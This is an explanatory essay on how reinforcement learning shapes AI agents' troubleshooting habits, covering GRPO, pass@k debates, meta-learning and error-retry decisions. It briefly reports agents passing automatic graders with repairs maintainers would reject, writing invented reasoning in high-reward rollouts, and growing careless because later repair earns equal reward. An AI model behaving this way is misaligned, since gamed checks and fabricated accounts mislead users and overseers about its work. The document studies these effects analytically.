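# Learned troubleshooting routines in AI agents and whether they can replace fluid adaptation

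## The claim that learned habits can replace adaptation

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action through a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and chooses the next action. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the behaviour in its successful attempts is made more likely. Agents trained this way tend to keep going when something breaks. They read the error message, look things up, retry, or try something else. People who study AI progress disagree about how widely these habits work, and in particular about whether an agent that has them will often need to work out anything new.

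Suppose a user asks an agent to install a small program that converts old survey maps and appears nowhere in the agent's training. The installation stops with an error because the compiler cannot find a file named libxml/parser.h. The file belongs to a missing dependency, which is other software that the program relies on. The agent reads the error, finds and installs the package that supplies the file, and runs the installation again, this time successfully. It does all this without knowing how the program converts maps.

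The missing file is an obstacle, meaning anything in the environment that stops the agent's current plan from working. The agent responded with a troubleshooting routine, which is a way of handling obstacles that does not depend on the subject matter. The same steps would have worked for a music player or a tax calculator.

In another case, the program installs cleanly, but an undocumented settings file full of unlabelled numbers controls its output, and searching turns up nothing. The agent has to change the numbers one at a time, checking the map after each change, and work out, for example, that the third number sets the unit of distance and that a negative value there flips the map upside down. The result is an abstraction, a rule or concept drawn from particular observations that predicts cases not yet seen. To form one, the agent needs fluid adaptation, the ability to work out from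 little experience how an unfamiliar situation operates when no stored method fits. Much of the disagreement is over how often real work resembles the settings file rather than the missing dependency.

### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on routines comes apart into four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning instils troubleshooting routines in agents.
2. The routines transfer to environments that were absent from training.
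3. Most of the obstacles that agents meet in real work yield to the routines.
4. When an obstacle yields to a routine, the agent needs no new abstraction.

If all four premises hold, an agent rarely needs fluid adaptation, and being bad at it does the agent little harm. But each premise can fail on its own, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The easiest claim to test is probably that reinforcement learning instils the routines. Researchers could plant the same faults for a model before and after the training, and count how often each version reads the error and recovers. If the earlier version recovers just as often, the routines came from somewhere else, most likely from pretraining, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of human text, including a good deal about fixing computers. It would also count against the premise if the later version finished more tasks but behaved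 no differently after an error, because the training would then have taught it something other than troubleshooting, perhaps only the names of common packages.

Transfer fails if the gains vanish in an environment held out of training. For example, an agent might recover from nine faults in ten in the software it practised on, but recover no more often in other software than it did before training. What it learned would then be specific to the software it practised on. A partial loss would be harder to interpret, because an agent could keep the habit of consulting documentation but be worse at understanding what it finds there.

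Testing the claim that learned routines can clear most obstacles requires counting obstacles in logs of real work, because whoever builds a benchmark chooses which obstacles it includes. The claim has some support, since most paid work consists of operations somebody has done before, using concepts already in books, and very few people invent a new concept in an ordinary week. But even an agent that clears most obstacles could fail most long tasks. Suppose a task contains 20 obstacles, and the agent must clear every one, with an independent 0.95 probability of clearing each. It would complete 0.95^20 of such tasks, or about 36%. At 0.99 per obstacle, it would complete about 82%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real obstacles are not independent and an agent can often go around one. If the few obstacles that routines can't clear require an abstraction, completing the task depends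 on fluid adaptation, even though the agent seldom has to use it.

A census of the obstacles that agents clear also depends on how success is judged. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), a sceptical essay on AI progress, discusses SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software projects. According to Reed, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. A census that relied on such graders would count many obstacles as cleared when the agent had only passed the automatic check.

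The argument is most likely to go wrong at premise 4, that routines require no new abstraction. The premise looks true by definition, but lists of troubleshooting routines usually include testing a guess. A guess about how an unfamiliar system behaves is already a candidate abstraction, and the agent has to get it from somewhere. If "routine" means only reading the error, looking it up and retrying, premise 4 is plausible, but it is much less plausible that routines overcome most obstacles, as premise 3 claims. If the word also covers proposing explanations and testing them, routines may well overcome most obstacles, but the agent is then doing fluid adaptation. An argument that uses the broad sense in premise 3 and the narrow sense in premise 4 doesn't support its conclusion.

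Experiments can partly test the premise that agents can clear routine obstacles without working out the underlying rule. After the agent clears an obstacle, the experimenter can present a variant in which the same command fails but the same rule still applies. If the agent goes straight to the right fix, it probably formed the rule while clearing the first obstacle. If it starts its search from scratch, it cleared the first obstacle without the rule, which fits the premise, though such an agent would be slow and expensive in a job full of these variants. An apparently routine obstacle that only rule-forming agents get past would count against the premise.

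### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The word "fluid" comes from psychology. In the 1940s the British-American psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that general intelligence consists of two abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to see relations in unfamiliar material, and psychologists measure it with puzzles such as completing a pattern of shapes. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has built up, and a vocabulary test is a fair measure of it. Cattell thought people build crystallized ability by using fluid ability. For example, a child reasons laboriously through one kind of problem and some years later just knows how to solve it.

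Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* applies the distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence to intelligent systems in general. Knowing the multiplication tables or playing very fast chess is chiefly crystallized, while proving a new theorem or playing slow chess depends more on reasoning on the spot. The essay also notes that knowledge helps with such reasoning, since a mathematician who knows the existing theorems well is more likely to prove a new one.

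A person has limited time to learn, so extensive knowledge is decent evidence of a quick mind. A language model reads more text than a person could in many lifetimes, so its knowledge is weak evidence of any other ability. *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses chess to separate recall from reasoning. It sorts positions by how close they are to the models' training text and evaluates play with a chess engine. Recall is the likelier explanation if a model plays well only near familiar positions, and reasoning is likelier if it also plays well far from them. The same design would suit troubleshooting, with obstacles in place of positions, except that there is no equivalent of a chess engine to grade each step in fixing a broken installation.

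François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC series of puzzle benchmarks, objects to treating skill as intelligence in the first place. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) Chollet argues that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough data or enough hand-written rules. So he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. Without its weights for the value of each task and for the level of skill, his formula comes to roughly this:

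intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with. Experience is the information it takes in while learning the task. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution is not determined by that experience.

Training text contains many examples of missing header files, so an agent that fixes one in the map program has large priors and faces little difficulty. By Chollet's measure it has shown very little intelligence, even though the user has a working program. The agent has almost no priors for the unlabelled settings file, so it scores high if it finds the rule after a handful of edits. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, presents agents with obstacles of this second kind. Someone who accepts the four premises can also accept Chollet's definition, as long as they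 add that users pay for working programs and that low efficiency on the rare settings file is tolerable.

Troubleshooting routines don't fit neatly into the distinction between crystallized and fluid ability. They are crystallized in that the agent learned them in training, yet they are useful when it faces an unfamiliar problem. One possible reading is that ways of exploring can crystallize too. After enough varied practice, a model may have stored, along with many answers, a method for probing a new system and revising its plan based on the results. If so, training can produce some fluid ability, and it makes little sense to ask whether an agent is "really" adapting or merely applying a habit.

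The opposing reading is that skills from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the variant in which a program checks the outcome of each task, stay narrow. The agent genuinely adapts within the range of tasks it has practised. Outside that range, it relies on the much weaker ability to learn from context that it gained in pretraining. On this view, capabilities stay uneven, and developers have to fill each gap by changing the training data.

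An agent that easily handles installation errors may have a crystallized habit of exploring or only a narrow skill, since either would explain its success. Testing the agent on a kind of system it was never trained on would help distinguish the two, because a habit of exploring should still help somewhat there, while a narrow skill should be almost useless.

### The laboratories' bet

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, sets out the optimistic case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He says the laboratories are betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of diverse environments will basically produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect this training to create general problem-solving skills, including the ability to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. This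 is close to premises 1 and 2, but more ambitious.

Patel also gives the optimists' answers to two worries. The first is that models learn very inefficiently during training, about a millionth as efficiently as people by his rough figure. Optimists reply that the developer trains a model once for use in billions of sessions, and that what matters is how quickly it learns within a session, which has been improving. The second worry is that models do not keep what they learn on the job. Optimists reply that a model might not need to if its context, the text it can attend to at one time, could hold six months of work.

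Patel is not convinced that RLVR generalizes that far and calls it an open empirical question. His test cases are deliberately extreme. For example, he asks whether such a model, dropped into Texas politics in 1948, could advise Lyndon Johnson on winning a Senate seat better than Johnson could manage himself. His one piece of evidence from inside an AI lab is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that performance may degrade when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then serves it on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones, but adds that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because handling a longer text and handling a longer project are different problems, and a model could be bad at one for reasons that have little to do with the other.

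Reed gives an unsympathetic account of Amodei's side of that conversation. He says Patel asked repeatedly about generalization, and every answer amounted to an analogy with the period of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, when pretraining began to generalize. The analogy does show that broad training can produce abilities nobody aimed at, but it is less clear that reinforcement learning has that breadth. Pretraining used text that already existed, whereas somebody has to build each environment for reinforcement learning. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that makes such environments, in which each one takes an engineer about a week and fixes a single failure seen in a leading model. To Reed, this looks like piecemeal progress, with models getting good at what they practise and not much else. He allows that he may be wrong about reinforcement learning, and asks why, if it does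 generalize better than this, the companies haven't done more to demonstrate it.

Laboratories' spending also provides some evidence. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, notes that a supply chain of companies builds environments to teach models to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might need. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, he argues, this "pre-baking" would be pointless, so the laboratories presumably expect their models to go on generalizing poorly. But Patel also grants that for common tools such as browsers and terminals, it is cheaper to teach the skill once during training than to have every copy of the model learn it again for every customer. This weakens the inference quite a lot, since a laboratory fully confident that its models would generalize well would still want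 to save the money.

Patel's better argument is an anecdote about a biologist whose recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner called this a textbook problem that would be easy to train a model for. Patel objects that it isn't practical to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Troubleshooting routines don't obviously help the agent here either. Nothing has broken, so there is no error to read, and reference works describe macrophages only in general. The agent could sensibly make a routine of asking the biologist for some labelled examples, but it would then have to work out the rule from them.

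Even so, Patel concedes much of premises 1 and 2. He writes that RLVR is producing an agent that can orient itself in an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies, and "iterate when it hits a roadblock". He thinks such an agent is competent enough to deploy in real work, where it can start to gain the experience it lacks. He expects most later improvement to come from what agents learn in use, provided somebody finds a good way to put those lessons back into the model.

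In *leogao's shortform*, a running series of posts, the machine-learning researcher leogao reports that a surprising share of cutting-edge research is spent on "annoying and stupid bottlenecks". A beginner's bottleneck might be installing CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, while an experienced researcher's might be a deadlock deep inside a training run spread over many machines. That makes obstacles common, but premise 3 also requires that a routine can resolve most of them, and leogao's account is mixed on that point. The standard response is to google the error message and run whatever command comes up, which leogao defends as often the best first move because it spares the researcher a loss of focus. But it is easy to keep doing this for too long, and at some point the researcher has to switch to actively understanding the code.

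This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that the mix of obstacles changes with the difficulty of the work. A survey of ordinary office tasks could therefore give a misleading picture of research. leogao concludes that an AI able to automate the loop would make research more pleasant but would probably still be quite far from automating research itself. A commenter on the post agrees that the gap in ability is large but doubts it will take long to close, because going from no skill to a little sometimes takes longer than going from a little to a lot.

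## How reinforcement learning makes troubleshooting a habit

When developers train an agent by RLVR, they check whether the finished task passed and use that one result to slightly adjust how likely the model is to repeat each step it took. They don't tell it to read error messages. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the reward as r = 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and r = 0 otherwise. Developers train the model to maximize the average of r over all tasks. For a software task, the check is usually a set of tests the program must pass.

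### One training step

In the map program example, installation stops at a missing file. The training software starts, say, eight copies of the agent from that point. Each copy's complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model's word choice is partly random. Two copies open the installation log, find the name of the missing file, install the package that contains it and finish the job, so each receives a reward of 1. The other six rerun the failed command or change unrelated settings until they run out of turns, and each receives 0.

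The next step is to calculate each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, does without that network and compares each rollout with the rest of its group. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as the de facto algorithm for RLVR. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, apply it to the whole rollouts of agents. For rollout i in a group of G, with reward R_i, the advantage is:

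A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) ÷ std(R_1, …, R_G)

The mean of the eight rewards is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the words in the two successful rollouts more likely in the same circumstances, and the words in the six failures less likely. GRPO also borrows a safeguard from PPO to limit how much one lucky group can change the model. Once a word's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, often 20%, moving it further no longer increases the objective.

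The size of the push depends on how many rollouts succeed:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare within its group. But if all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. Training can therefore reinforce a habit only where the habit already works sometimes. Even an agent that solves a task in 1% of its attempts will produce at least one success in only about 8% of groups of eight. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the same reason for thinking that RLVR might be unable to add abilities: a model that never samples a correct solution never gets a reward.

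GRPO also assigns credit crudely. If one of the successful copies needlessly listed the contents of a directory, that command gets the same +1.73 as opening the log. If two of the six failed copies also opened the log but misread it, the average advantage is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) ÷ 4 = +0.58 across the four rollouts that include log reading, and −0.58 across the four that don't. Reading the log is still reinforced overall, because the rollouts that include it did better on average than the whole group. The directory listing should appear about equally often in good and bad rollouts, so the increases and decreases in its probability should roughly cancel out over many groups.

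### Why a habit might gain more than a fix

Suppose a training run contains 1,000 tasks. Reading the log helps in 300 of them, and installing a particular package helps in two. Training then reinforces log reading far more often than installing that package. If the same weights govern how the model responds to different errors, these updates add up, and the agent becomes more likely to read a log even when the error is new to it.

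This is a hypothesis. The model could earn the same rewards in training by instead learning 300 separate associations, each linking one kind of error message to one response. The only way to find out which it learned is to test it in environments it wasn't trained on. The effect may also fade as training continues. Once all eight copies read the log every time, successes and failures no longer differ in log reading, so its average advantage is zero. They may still differ in whether the copy knew the right package, in which case further training would mostly teach package names.

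A result in *RAGEN* slightly supports the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and varied the number of different puzzles while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed. When trained with 4 attempts per puzzle, the model later solved 25.4% of puzzles in a version with new vocabulary, compared with 20.2% when trained on fewer puzzles with 32 attempts each. However, the test had 256 puzzles, so the five-point gap could easily be noise.

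### The habits a model starts with

If training only multiplies what already works, a model's starting habits should matter a great deal. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a number game. The player combines a few numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' written reasoning:

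- verification, which means checking a result against the goal
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, where the model breaks the problem into steps
- backward chaining, which is reasoning from the target back towards the given numbers.

The researchers trained two models of about three billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way, using PPO for 250 steps with four rollouts per puzzle. Both started at similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama reached about 30%. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to count the behaviours. Qwen had used all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. A much larger Llama, with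 70 billion parameters, used the behaviours more than the small one did but still rarely backtracked.

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so this comparison alone couldn't show that the behaviours caused the improvement. The researchers therefore taught Llama the behaviours before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles that showed chosen combinations of the behaviours, then briefly trained Llama on 1,000 examples of a given combination. After this training, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level or higher. In two control conditions, the examples contained either no reasoning or placeholder text as long as the real reasoning. Llama then ended at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

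The most informative condition used only examples that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers. Llama improved as much with these as with correct examples. It evidently needed to learn the way of working, and it could do so without any correct solutions. This fits the idea of a troubleshooting routine fairly well.

When the priming included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. But each of those two survived when the priming paired it only with backtracking, so whether a habit lasts seems to depend on which others are available.

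Countdown priming is specific to Countdown, so the researchers also tried more general training data. They selected mathematical web pages that displayed the behaviours, had a larger model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens (word fragments) of the rewritten text. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. Using a control set of pages with few of the behaviours led to limited improvement.

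The experiments suggest that earlier training has to supply the troubleshooting habit before reinforcement learning can make it frequent. This is weaker than the first premise, that reinforcement learning instils the routines. However, the experiments involve only small models and one arithmetic game, Countdown. Checking whether 8 × 35 exceeds a target is much easier than checking whether a program works, and Countdown returns no error messages. Counting habits in written reasoning can also mislead. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of verifying phrases would have recorded this as a loss of verification.

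### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning ever does more than make existing behaviour more frequent. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that it doesn't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a problem has a pass@1 of 2% on that problem, but a pass@128 of about 92%. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, the trained model should score higher than the base model (the version before this training) even at large k.

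In their tests, the opposite happened. The researchers compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on six sets of mathematics problems, and ran similar comparisons for programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

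With enough attempts, a base model might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was valid. Programming tasks, which are difficult to pass by luck, showed the same pattern, so guessing probably doesn't explain the base model's success.

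The conclusion is less damaging for troubleshooting than it sounds, because a user normally gets only one attempt from the agent. If the base model reads the log in one attempt out of fifty and training makes this a habit, so that the agent does it nearly every time, pass@k may show no new ability, but the user has a much better agent. The conclusion is a bigger problem for the hope that the same training will produce fluid adaptation, because that would require solutions the base model almost never finds.

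*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites two lines of reply. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training does expand the range of problems a model can solve if it goes on long enough. Yuan and colleagues (2025) attribute apparent gains to the model recombining skills it already has.

Recombining existing skills makes it hard to say what counts as a new ability. Suppose a base model gets each step of a task right 60% of the time, training raises this to 90%, and the steps are independent. On a 10-step task, the base model succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, which gives it about a 79% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Judged by pass@256, training would seem to have added fairly little. On a 20-step task, the base model's chance of succeeding within 256 attempts falls below 1%, while the trained model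 succeeds in 12% of single attempts. Training would now seem to have added a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues for a similar view, that RLVR improves subtasks the model can sometimes solve and so builds chains of reasoning that were absent before.

Experiments on whether models can recombine learned skills have had mixed results. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on problems made by chaining two others helps with chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on those longer chains, compared with 40.3% after training without chained problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle new formula structures and larger sets of numbers than they had trained on, though some lopsided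 structures stayed difficult. But *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that learned two mathematical skills separately, often scoring above 69% on each, and then almost always failed at problems that required both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a possible reason for some of the disagreement. A model first learned from worked examples, then practised problems of three to five parts by reinforcement learning. If the examples included some two-part problems, practice greatly improved its performance on the longer ones. If they included only single-part problems, practice produced no improvement, although the model had every skill it needed. This resembles the row of the table with no successes, where training has nothing to reinforce. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that its result is in tension with that of Yuan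 and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. A developer who wants an agent to read a log, look up the message and test the fix should therefore probably train it on the whole sequence.

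Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that models might gain new abilities by interacting with an environment over many turns. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues claim to have found this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 problems to answer questions with a search tool. They then gave the base and trained versions 64 attempts at each of 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. Each attempt allowed up to five rounds of searching. The base model solved 77 questions and the trained agent solved 81, gaining five and losing one.

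That is weak evidence for a new ability. If each of the six questions had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The base model might also be able to solve a question it failed 64 times. Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the gain as a shift of probability towards strategies the base model already had, which is close to Yue's account. Their comparison with imitation is stronger. A copy of the same model that learned from expert solutions to the same 200 problems solved 73 questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved.

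Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, still describe the question as open, but they locate the change more precisely. They had a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, write solutions to 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Whenever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's token, which happened at about 4% of positions. The base model alone solved 10.0% of problems per attempt and the trained model 19.3%. With the inserted tokens, the base model solved 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Inserting only the trained model's opening word, "Alright", recovered 35%. Most of the rest came from later tokens, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit.

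On this evidence, the base model can write nearly everything in a good solution but makes a few decisions badly. For an agent, one such decision might be whether to open the log or rerun the command. Once it opens the log, it may already have the skills to finish the task. Zhang and colleagues studied only mathematics, so this is an analogy, but it suggests that a small change in behaviour could have a large effect on the results, because each choice affects everything that follows.

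### Exploration as a learned procedure

Research that predates large language models gives another reason to think that a learned habit can deal with new situations. In meta-reinforcement learning, a network trains on many related tasks and learns a procedure for working out each new one. Duan and colleagues published this idea in 2016 in *RL²*, as did Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

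Both used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. In the simplest experiments, the task was a bandit, a row of slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Training adjusted the network's weights over many bandits, each with new payouts, and the network received its own previous action and reward as input. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on bandits with payouts it had not encountered. It tried several arms, kept the results in its memory and increasingly chose the better arms. Slow learning during training had produced a faster kind of learning that did not require changing the weights.

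One of the DeepMind experiments especially resembles troubleshooting. One of ten arms paid far more money than the other nine. An eleventh arm paid very little, but the size of its payout revealed which arm was the good one. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then go straight to the good arm. It gave up some immediate reward for information, much as an agent uses a turn to read a log even though reading it doesn't fix anything. In *RL²*, a network similarly used what it found on its first visit to a maze to take a shorter route to the goal on its second.

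For a language-model agent, the context can serve as the network's memory. It accumulates a record of commands and results during a session, and the trained model chooses its next action from that record. A fixed policy can therefore be a procedure for exploring. But the bandits and mazes in these tests came from the same families as the ones in training. The network had to discover which arm paid best, but it had already learned that arms have payouts and that one of them might be informative. An agent facing the map program's unlabelled settings file may first have to work out what the numbers represent.

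### Habits that training can damage

Zhu and colleagues ran a test similar to the planted-fault test proposed earlier, comparing Qwen3-4B before and after training. They used FrozenLake, a game of crossing a frozen grid without falling into holes, and DeepCoder-MT, in which the model writes programs over several turns. They put the base and trained models in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each. They scored the game actions by calculating the best possible continuation and the coding actions by running tests on the code.

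Training didn't improve individual actions in ordinary situations, where the trained model chose better than the base model in 42.8% of FrozenLake cases and 46.8% of programming cases. After the researchers inserted a mistake into the preceding step, the trained model chose better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases, respectively. When both models continued from the same mistakes, the trained model finished 51.3% of the games and 38.5% of the programs, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the base model. This is good evidence that training can teach recovery itself, at least in these two tasks. It isn't specifically evidence about reading error messages, since a bad move in FrozenLake doesn't have to produce one.

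With only a quarter of the usual number of turns, the trained model did worse than the base model, solving 29.2% of the programming tasks in eight attempts compared with 34.0%. With all the turns available, it did better, solving 59.0% compared with 48.3%. This can happen because an agent receives a reward of 1 whether it gets the program right immediately or breaks it and repairs it later, so training gives no direct incentive to avoid the mistake. In a job where some actions can't be undone, such as deleting records from a database, this kind of training could do more harm than good.

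Zhu and colleagues made the model's early steps less careless by varying the number of turns allowed during training, from a tenth of the usual limit to the full limit, and telling the model how many turns it had left. The resulting model solved 38.1% of the programming tasks with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them. So learning to recover doesn't have to make a model careless in its early steps.

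Training can also destroy the variety it depends on. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained half-billion-parameter models on simple games, including Sokoban, FrozenLake and a bandit. Performance often improved at first and then collapsed. In the bandit game, early rollouts contained varied reasoning about which option to choose, while later ones repeated nearly the same phrases. The researchers call this the "Echo Trap". Training amplifies a pattern that earned rewards early on, and the alternatives disappear from the rollouts.

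The advantage formula makes this difficult to escape. As the rollouts in a group become alike, so do their rewards, which leaves little to compare. Training can't reinforce a habit that no longer appears in the rollouts, however useful it would be on the next problem. A drop in reward variation is also an early warning of collapse. In one FrozenLake run, the variation dropped sharply at step 40, but average reward didn't collapse until step 90. By the time the weight updates suddenly became very large, recovery was unlikely.

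One remedy was to train only on the starting situations where the agent's results varied most. In FrozenLake runs with PPO, keeping the most variable 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. The filtering helped GRPO only modestly, and GRPO remained less stable. This filtering also discards tasks where every attempt fails, so it can't help with habits that never work at the start.

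Even when an agent keeps succeeding, it may stop reasoning about what it does. During Sokoban training, the average length of written reasoning fell from 307 tokens to about 90 in 200 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that a reward for the final result can't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error, and they found high-reward rollouts in which the agent's account of the game was incoherent or invented. An agent trained this way to troubleshoot could learn to try fixes until one works while losing the habit of finding out what is wrong. The loss might not show in its training scores, since reasoning may not have helped much in simple games. A version trained to act without written reasoning scored 20.7% on the original Sokoban puzzles, almost the same as the 21.5% of the version that reasoned.

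## Reading an error and choosing to retry, repair or stop

An agent that responds to every error in the same way will mishandle some, because a dropped connection, a mistyped argument and a missing permission call for different actions. To handle an error well, the agent has to notice that something failed, classify the failure, choose a suitable action and check whether it worked. An error message makes the failure easy to notice, but the agent still has to do the other three steps. A silent failure is harder to notice because it returns a normal-looking but wrong result.

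### Four kinds of error

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors into four kinds according to the right next action. In the map program example, they could look like this:

| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The package server is briefly overloaded and returns "503 Service Unavailable" | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The installer rejects a command because the output folder "must not be empty" | Correct the value and call again |
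| Unrecoverable | The map archive refuses access because the user has no licence | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | The compiler cannot find libxml/parser.h | Depends on the context |

When a file is missing, the agent might have mistyped a path, or it might need another package or something only the user can supply. It has to investigate before choosing whether to retry, repair or stop, often by consulting documentation or looking for another tool.

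The same error message can call for different responses. Woo and colleagues built software that classifies errors by keywords, and it treats "Unauthorized" as unrecoverable. But *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) includes a test in which the agent's login has expired and the agent can log in again with credentials from earlier in the conversation. An agent that never had credentials should stop when it gets the same message. When Woo and colleagues ran their keyword rules on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures that they hadn't looked at while writing the rules, the software attached the right advice to only 29.8% of the explicit errors, the wrong advice to 3.9%, and none to the rest. A language model should do better than a keyword list if it uses the whole conversation.

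### How many times to retry

Suppose an error message is uninformative, and the agent knows from experience that 70% of such faults are transient. Suppose also that each retry of a transient fault works half the time, while a retry of a persistent fault never works. Out of 1,000 faults, 700 are transient and 300 persistent. After one retry of each, 350 of the transient faults are still failing, along with all 300 persistent ones. The chance that a fault still failing is transient is therefore 350 ÷ 650, or 0.54. After n failed retries, it is:

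P(transient) = (0.7 × 0.5^n) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5^n + 0.3)

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the fault is transient | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

How long an agent should keep retrying depends on how much time a retry takes and how much time a success would save. If a retry takes one minute and a success saves five minutes of investigation, retrying is worthwhile as long as its chance of working is above 0.2. If that chance falls below 0.2 after two failed retries, the agent should stop retrying and start investigating.

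A more informative message changes the answer. Suppose "Service Unavailable" is ten times as likely to come from a transient fault as from a persistent one. The odds of a transient fault then rise from 7:3 to 70:3, a probability of 0.96. After three failed retries the probability is still 0.74, so a fourth is worthwhile. If the message is instead "permission denied", and this is ten times as likely to come from a persistent fault, the probability of a transient fault starts at 0.19. The agent shouldn't retry even once, because the first retry would work less than 10% of the time. With these numbers, the content of the message affects the decision more than the number of failed retries.

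The calculation is too simple because it treats each retry as an independent trial. If a server is down for ten minutes, every retry in the first ten seconds will fail, so three quick failures are hardly more informative than one. Waiting longer between retries makes each failure better evidence that the fault is persistent. The calculation also assumes that retrying is harmless, which is false if the call was a payment that may already have gone through.

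### Whether models diagnose the error

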